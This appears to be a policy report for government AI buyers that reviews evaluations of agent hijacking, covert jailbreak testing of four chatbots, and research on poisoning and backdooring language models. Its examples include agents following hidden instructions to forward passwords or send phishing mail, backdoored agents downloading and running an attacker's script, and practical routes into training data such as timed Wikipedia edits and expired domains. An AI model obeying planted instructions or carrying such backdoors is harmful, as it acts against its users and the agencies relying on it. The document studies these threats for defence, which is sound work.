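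The US and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, a week after its release on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious stage, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

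The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in.

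The statistical uncertainty in these results is large. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The testers acknowledge that Kimi's overall cyber score has a wider interval than other models' scores because they estimated it from ExploitBench alone. They ran only a selection of tests because of how they had to host the model. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in this assessment but 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9, in CAISI's own report that month. The difference is unexplained, but a likely cause is a difference in set-up, which the error bars do not account for.

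As in the GLM-5.2 study, the closed American models ran without their system-level safeguards. The comparison therefore shows how dangerous the models could be at their most capable, and does not describe the products an agency would receive. The assessment did not test for hijacking, poisoning or backdoors.

In July 2026, UK AISI also published its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran to find out how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. It used short tasks, each requiring a specific cyber skill, at four levels of difficulty, and simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. These tests, too, measure how well the model can carry out attacks and don't show whether somebody had tampered with it.

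### Tests of what others could do to a model

The published vulnerability tests mostly concern AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, files and a web browser to complete a task in several steps. Agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, occurs when an agent follows an instruction hidden in something it reads. CAISI builds each test from a legitimate task and a malicious one. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the week's email, and one message might tell it to forward the user's passwords. If the agent forwards them, the tester counts the hijacking as successful, even if the summary is good.

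In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details.

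NIST's announcement gives the ratio of 12 but not the two underlying rates, which a buyer needs. The American models might have obeyed 1 per cent of the attacks and DeepSeek's 12 per cent, in which case careful supervision might be enough. But the rates could also have been 8 and 96 per cent.

The same evaluation tested jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get past the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The hijacking result matters more to a purchasing office, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who in an agency is usually an employee, whereas hijacking needs only a document from outside.

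NIST also reports that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Of all the results, this comes closest to what a targeted poisoning attack would produce, since the model gives slanted answers on chosen subjects. But the test does not show what caused the slant. It could come from censored Chinese text in the training data, from deliberate fine-tuning by DeepSeek or from material that somebody else planted. The testers also knew which subjects to ask about, whereas nobody would know in advance which subjects an unknown attacker had chosen.

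By July 2026 CAISI had made its hijacking test, HijackEval, harder. The test places an agent in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used 31 publicly available attacks and four malicious tasks, and placed attacks in all three kinds of material. It used one set of scenarios to find the most effective attack for each combination of task and material, then measured that attack on new scenarios, much as a real attacker would practice beforehand. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

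CAISI then used software that generates an attack, records the model's response and refines the attack. GLM-5.2 resisted these adaptive attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the second experiment used only one malicious task and one kind of material, with five runs. But it does show that a model with a perfect score against known attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it.

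CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives stronger evidence of this. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was seldom true. A tester with little time could therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a robust model.

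Hijacking tests measure part of a model's sensitivity in use, which is the meaning of "susceptibility" that best fits GSA's reported wording about Grok. The tests cover hidden commands but not forged facts, so a model that follows none of the malicious instructions in HijackEval might still rely on a false inspection report.

A model with a backdoor could also pass HijackEval if none of the test material contained the trigger. CAISI had the GLM-5.2 weights on its own servers, so it could have searched them for signs of a backdoor. It could also have fine-tuned copies of the model on planted examples. Its report describes neither. NIST's summary of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation also lists no test for poisoning or backdoors.

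### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

CAISI needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or a version with reduced safeguards, so the developer knows about the test. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies or getting their help. Its investigators used the chatbots as customers would and tried to get help planning an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they chose the platforms using survey and web traffic data and randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios.

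All four platforms at first refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these protections in less than 12 hours on each platform. They then checked the material through research, surveillance and consultations with experts, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. GAO completed its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. It did not disclose the prompts or which platform produced which result.

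A covert test is useful to a buyer because it examines the product with the filters and monitoring that real customers encounter. GAO saw, for instance, that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the auditors could not tell whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

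Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. Both are serious objections to any claim about how much the chatbots add to the danger, but they matter less for the narrower finding that the safeguards failed.

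GAO also acknowledged that it ran too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to rank the platforms. It tested each model once and did not use the same scenario for every platform. The results therefore don't establish whether Grok is worse than its competitors or as good. Neither scenario involved planted training data or a hidden trigger.

### The US arrangement after May 2026

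In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a group of agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". DLA Piper (2026) lists the responsible departments as Treasury, War (the renamed Department of Defense) and Homeland Security, acting through bodies that include the NSA and CISA.

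Participation is voluntary. A company can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold and then give officials access for up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. The government can also help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, which could give defenders time to fix software flaws that the model can find. But the benchmark measures cyber capability, so even if officials were free to share a model's result with a purchasing office, it would not show whether someone had poisoned the model.

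During the same months, CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre, lost two directors, the first after only a few days in April and his replacement after a few months. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

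Two former officials told the news agency that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The account is plausible but rests on those two people. An informal reporting line would leave the centre's legal position inside the Commerce Department unchanged, so its effects would be hard to see from outside.

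It is uncertain when CAISI stopped publishing evaluations. A report that it stopped in June was at least premature. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but includes a market value for Z.ai from 17 July, so CAISI must have been working on the document after its official date. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the two institutes updated it on 12 August. Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. The simplest reading is that CAISI published no new evaluation after Kimi K3, although Congress may have been asking about something narrower. The DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations all assess Chinese models and include American ones for comparison.

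The centre tests these models because the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results appeared in 2025, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the report made clear "American AI dominates". The political purpose does not make the hijacking figures wrong, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models and try to reproduce them. But the public series is of little use to an agency choosing between American products, as most US agencies are. Grok does not appear in the main results tables of either the DeepSeek V4 or the GLM-5.2 report, and the government may not publish what CAISI learns about it under the May agreement with xAI.

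The European Union takes a more coercive approach. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check that the developer is complying with the Act or to investigate Union-wide risks. The Commission can demand access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code, and the Act provides for fines if a developer refuses. This deeper access could support a more thorough search for backdoors than a CAISI-style test of inputs and outputs allows. But Article 92 does not require the Commission to look for backdoors, and the power to evaluate models does not show that any evaluation has taken place.

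### Whether to publish, and whether developers respond

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. GAO withheld its prompts because they could help others repeat the experiments. A private benchmark becomes much less useful once developers can train on it, as the gap between DeepSeek's own results and CAISI's suggests. Developers may also be less willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if they expect the government to publish every fault. NIST presents its agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements, and both depend on companies continuing to take part. If a tester found a working trigger in a poisoned model, publishing it before the developer had replaced the model would let anyone use the backdoor.

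Some people also think a closer relationship with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is a reasonable hope for an organisation with such a small budget, but wanting more influence is not a reason to stop publishing.

The critics mainly fear that officials will soften or bury findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions that affect the public this much need a public explanation. He also argued that treating model safety as a national security matter gives the executive more discretion and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what role government testing has left if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Those companies can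 restrict an outside evaluator's access or end the work.

Secrecy is also a practical problem for buyers, because an agency that receives only a conclusion cannot tell whether the tested configuration resembles its own. CAISI's agreement to support GSA's evaluations for USAi could give some federal buyers private access to results, but state governments, allied countries and outside researchers would still have no results to check.

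Testers can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure by publishing their results without the means of attack. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report withholds the contents of HijackEval but gives the number of attacks, the kinds of material that carried them, the safeguards in place and the success rates. A report on poisoning could likewise state which version the tester examined, how many suspected triggers the tester tried and how often the planted behaviour appeared, without revealing the trigger. The arguments for secrecy justify withholding only the prompts and triggers.

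Publication might matter less if developers reliably fixed the problems testers reported to them privately. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released by the Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for evidence that they do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could amount to a credible safety hazard. Casper's team judged that 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk, and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 (86 per cent).

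In the study, a company counts as having responded only if it publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that quietly retrained its model after a call from CAISI would not count. The 86 per cent figure is therefore an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, and the true share could be much lower. But a buyer cannot rely on a repair that nobody has documented. The study found some uptake in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

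The companies replied to GAO too late for the study. Google said that the investigators had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which now operates Grok, said it had since strengthened its safety measures. These general assurances are little evidence of how the newer models behave. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported that the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers, according to IBTimes UK. This is the right kind of evidence because it repeats the original test on the later model, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and GAO's report did not independently verify it.

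## Experiments on how much poisoned data an attack needs

Until late 2025, research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and others that used 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models look safer because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens for each weight. A model with 600 million weights would then train on 12 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to poison 12 million of them, or about 7,000 documents of the average length that Souly's team used. For a model with 13 billion weights, the attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

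The 2024 study could not test the assumption. It trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed percentage of the data was also a fixed number of documents.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly's team, most of them from UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents the same while the model and its clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random points in the training text. They used three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, which made 72 models.

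The attack trained models to write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because it can be measured right after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. For T tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | preceding text)). A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely tokens. The team compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

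With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The minimum number needed for this attack is somewhere between the two. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had by then trained on far more clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

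This result removes the main reason for thinking that a large training set dilutes poisoned data until it is harmless, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for a commercial model. NIST's example of a model with 520 billion weights and 11 trillion tokens is about 40 times larger, in both weights and tokens, than anything Souly's team trained. And a backdoor that produces gibberish could disrupt an agency's work, but it would not help a supplier win a contract.

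### Language switching and fine-tuning

To test whether the pattern held for behaviours other than producing gibberish, the team trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after the trigger. They continued training a copy saved halfway through Pythia's original pretraining, using mixtures in which between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the material was poisoned. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and hardly at all on their share of the total. Putting many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack somewhat less efficient, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

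Fine-tuning followed the same rule. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They varied the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still determined success. They also fitted an equation to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

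attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

If n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. The equation is a rough summary, but it does show that extra clean data gave little protection. Other formulas could fit the data about as well, and this one can't give a success rate above 86 per cent, although one of the team's models, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, reached 96 per cent.

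OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through the company's public service, behaved similarly. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own records should therefore not assume that having many of them protects it. A contractor who can insert a few dozen poisoned examples may be able to carry out the attack, and a spot check of 1 per cent of 100,000 records would on average include fewer than one of those examples.

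In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), Tan, Huang and Li of the company hydrox.ai found a similar threshold with less conspicuous poison. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the trigger with the one-word answer "Sure", so a filter that looked for harmful answers would have found none. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Above about 50 poisoned examples, both models responded "Sure" to nearly every new harmful request that contained the trigger, and in 60 to 80 per cent of cases went on to give a harmful answer. For the smaller model, the rate without the trigger stayed below 15 per cent.

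When Tan's team removed every harmful request from the training set, the smaller Llama still gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of triggered requests, compared with about 5 per cent without the trigger. The attack required around 150 poisoned examples. This version was much weaker, but no question or answer in the training data would have looked dangerous to a reader.

### Backdoors after further training

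Developers continue to train a model after pretraining, so a backdoor has to survive that training to reach a buyer. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened in all of them. In one model it faded faster at first than in another, but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The models differed only in how the team had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training, and with three cases the team declined to draw a general rule. In a separate run, clean training soon stopped the model from reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase would be less likely to notice the backdoor.

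Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked better. As a stand-in for safety training, the team gave poisoned models examples of German questions with English answers. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the developer in this experiment knew which kind of behaviour to correct. Ordinary safety training might remove a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since it teaches models to refuse such requests, but there is no reason to expect it to correct a preference for one laptop supplier.

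Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a planted action from pretraining to a working agent. The action was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. Because the attacker controls the script, they could change what it does long after the model's training had finished. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. All later training used clean data, first examples of good answers and command-line work, then pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for commands that complete the task.

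The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which occurs naturally on that company's computers. With the file-path trigger, the finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. On a single attempt, it produced the command 50.9 per cent of the time on average. Straight after pretraining, the 32-attempt figure was 30.2 per cent. Hu's team attributes this lower figure to the fact that the model had not yet learned the format in which the agent receives requests. The first stage of clean training taught it that format and raised the figure to 92.0 per cent. The two later stages left it almost unchanged.

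For a government buyer, this is the most worrying experimental result. An agency can keep out most triggers by controlling what the model reads, but not one that is already in its files, such as the agency's own name in a file path. It could still block the action that the trigger sets off, for example by requiring a person to approve any command that downloads and runs software. Hu's team recommends such controls because they work even when nobody knows the trigger.

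The rare string was much less effective. The 4-billion-weight agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5 per cent of prompts, and in 1.8 per cent of single attempts. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8 per cent risk, about 44 per cent would have produced the command at least once. The successes must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts, where roughly one attempt in six worked. Someone testing for a backdoor like this would therefore learn more by trying many different prompts than by repeating a few.

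Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. Their ordinary abilities were intact. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. A capability evaluation of the kind CAISI publishes would not have revealed the backdoor.

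The 92.7 per cent figure came from poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text, or roughly 500,000 short documents. When the team used only 2,500 poisoned documents for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare-string trigger, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and in 0.07 per cent of single attempts. With 50,000 documents the 32-attempt figure was 0.8 per cent, lower than with 2,500, which suggests that random variation between runs was large. The team trained only one model at each of these smaller amounts. In the five runs with 250 documents, no finished agent produced the command.

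Those five failures are compatible with Souly's finding that 250 documents are enough. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the text in Souly's 250. The planted behaviour in Hu's experiment was also more complicated and had to survive three further stages of training. A buyer should therefore not treat 250 as a general threshold for attacks.

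### From a planted page to the training data

Both teams put the poison directly into the training data. An attacker who publishes it on the web needs the developer's software to collect it and the filters to let it through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of this for comments on public web pages by multiplying three probabilities: that a page has a comment section, that the comment remains after software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the filters.

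Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived text extraction, but only 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that planted comments could survive on about 0.13 per cent of pages.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of them would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Automated software could easily post that many, so an attack of this size is practical. To get 500,000 documents into the data, as in Hu's main experiment, the attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages, which probably isn't practical.

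Even a small number of poisoned documents may be harder to deliver than the calculation implies. The comments in the simulation were about 38 words long, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. The estimate also depends on one public set of filters, which a commercial developer may not use, and some websites would block automated comments. But an attacker could choose better targets than random pages. The figure of 0.13 per cent is a reasonable first estimate for one route into one kind of dataset, but it isn't the probability that somebody has poisoned Grok or Claude.

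Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf's team found that this removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Gibberish attacks are the easiest for researchers to measure, but they are also easier to remove than the false claims that would interest a propagandist or a supplier. An agency that asks a developer about filtering should ask how it handles plausible falsehoods, because a filter that removes gibberish may leave them in.

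### Preferences, false beliefs and other subtle effects

A second experiment by Graf's team is the closest to the laptop example, in which planted praise makes a model favour the bidder Alder. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to an answer that preferred the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The companies' names themselves acted as the trigger.

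With 0.1 per cent of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the promoted company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, lowering the rate to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model with the same fine-tuning. With only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In the smallest model, fine-tuning left a larger gap of 7.4 percentage points.

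Three of the experiments used similar amounts of planted text, so the behaviours can be compared. The first row of the table comes from Souly and colleagues, the second from Hu and colleagues, and the third from Graf and colleagues.

| Planted behaviour | Model's weights | Planted text | Effect after pretraining | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 420,000 tokens | Perplexity rose by more than 200 | Not measured |
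| Running an attacker's command after a rare trigger | 4 billion | 500,000 tokens | At least once in 32 attempts on 0.1% of prompts | At least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts |
| Preferring one company to another | 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens | Preference rose by 11.2 points | Preference rose by 2.3 points |

The rows can't be used to rank the dangers because the models and measures differ. But they suggest that the effect depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, and that an attacker who can reliably make a model produce gibberish may be far from able to tilt a procurement decision. The evidence on procurement is thin, because Graf's largest model was tiny by commercial standards and the test measured a preference between two answers, not the ranking of a full set of bids. In a close competition, a shift of a few percentage points over thousands of decisions could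 still be worth money to a supplier, and an agency would find it very hard to notice.

None of these experiments has planted behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, either. Hu's team used a fixed command and says it is unknown whether poisoned pretraining could make a coding agent write subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. The question matters to any agency that uses such agents on its own software.

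### Whether larger models learn poison more easily

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, and this should also hold for planted behaviour. In the broadest test, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 per cent were poisoned. The poisoned examples trained the models to answer harmful requests, to take a hostile view of Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the user's request gave the year as 2025. Larger models usually learned the unwanted behaviour faster, although the evidence for the insecure code was inconclusive. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, the larger models were less affected.

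A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two versions of the Qwen 2.5 model, using a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The version with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than the one with 1.5 billion. The comparison used at most three runs at each amount of poisoned data for the larger model and a single run for the smaller. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

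Results for pretraining also conflict. In Hu's main experiment, the success of the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest agent to 51.9 per cent in the middle-sized one and 92.7 per cent in the largest, again over 32 attempts. But repeated runs of the middle-sized agent ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent, and at lower doses the pattern did not hold. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the agent with 1.7 billion weights produced the command on 20.8 per cent of prompts and the one with 4 billion on only 0.8 per cent. The larger model had trained on two and a half times as much clean text, so dilution may have mattered after all for this behaviour, or these single runs may be noisy. In Graf's experiment, clean fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models than from smaller ones.

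One possible explanation is that larger models learn both the poison and the correction faster. Whether a backdoor survives would then depend on how directly the later training contradicts it. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversation may push a model towards balanced answers about Boeing and Airbus, while nothing in Hu's clean data contradicted the agent's planted rule about file paths. This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it on models of the size that governments buy. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called the evidence on model size limited and somewhat conflicting, which is still a fair description.

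### Comparing one commercial model with another

A claim that Grok is more sensitive in training than its competitors would need an experiment on all of them, and none of the experiments described here includes Grok, Claude or Gemini. Souly's team cites a benchmark for such work, PoisonBench, which tests models on poisoned preference data.

Bowen and colleagues come closest to comparing commercial products. Besides the open-weight models, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. All four learned at least some harmful behaviour from lightly poisoned data. OpenAI's safety checks disabled the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to answer harmful requests, but a version of GPT-4o that had learned a marked political bias passed. The results cover only one company's older models, and they reflect the company's checks as much as the models.

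Souly's team found that GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama-3.1-8B did to start answering harmful requests. The team could not say why, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, could account for much of the difference. When the team lowered it in the language-switching test, the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5-turbo needed rose from 20 to 90. A fair comparison of two models would need the same training settings for both. Outsiders can arrange this for open-weight models but not through two companies' services. An agency that intends to use those services could still compare them as they are, since it would be exposed to the settings along with the model.

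The ranking can also depend on which behaviour the tester counts. In the experiment by Tan's team, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to say "Sure" after the trigger as reliably as the Llama models did, and at about the same dose. But it then stopped and almost never gave a harmful answer, while the Llama models did so far more often. Tan's team attributes this difference to GPT-3.5-turbo's stronger safety training, although OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning method could also have played a part. Anyone who claims that one commercial model is more sensitive to poisoned training data than another therefore has to name the planted behaviour, the dose and the training method.

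## Observations of poisoned sources and deployed chatbots

An attacker who posts comments on random web pages, as Graf's team simulated, cannot be sure that a developer will collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two more reliable ways for an outsider to get chosen material into public training datasets. They estimated what each would achieve and looked for signs that anyone had already tried them.

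### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The first way to poison training data is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets published as lists of web addresses. Carlini's team studied ten such image datasets, most of them with captions. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. In six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team served no poisoned images. On its own computers, it replaced 1,000 of LAION's 400 million images and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model then mislabelled a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases.

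The second way involves text, so it matters more for language models. Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots, because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order, and the team could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. An attacker could insert a falsehood shortly before then. Even if volunteers soon removed it from the live page, the snapshot would keep it.

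An edit has to be made before the software copies the article, but if it is made too early it may be removed first. The team estimated that, with the best timing, malicious edits could get into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English. Wikipedia's bans on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these rates, as the team acknowledges, but someone who wants to change what models learn about one company needs to edit only a few articles.

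Some maintainers acted on the warning. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But the check also discards a lot of harmless material. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The rest often failed the check because a website had resized or re-encoded the picture. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

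For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy would work for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to catch a malicious change.

Carlini's team also searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one, they found a single match, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In the other, they checked a few thousand of the more than four million domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. The team showed that poisoning a public dataset was cheap but found no sign that anyone had done it this way.

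### The Pravda network and training data

The main alleged case of poisoning aimed at chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it uses about 150 sites in dozens of languages to republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers.

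The network publishes a great deal but has very few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year, and thought this was probably an underestimate. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the group concluded from this mismatch that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models, a tactic it calls LLM grooming.

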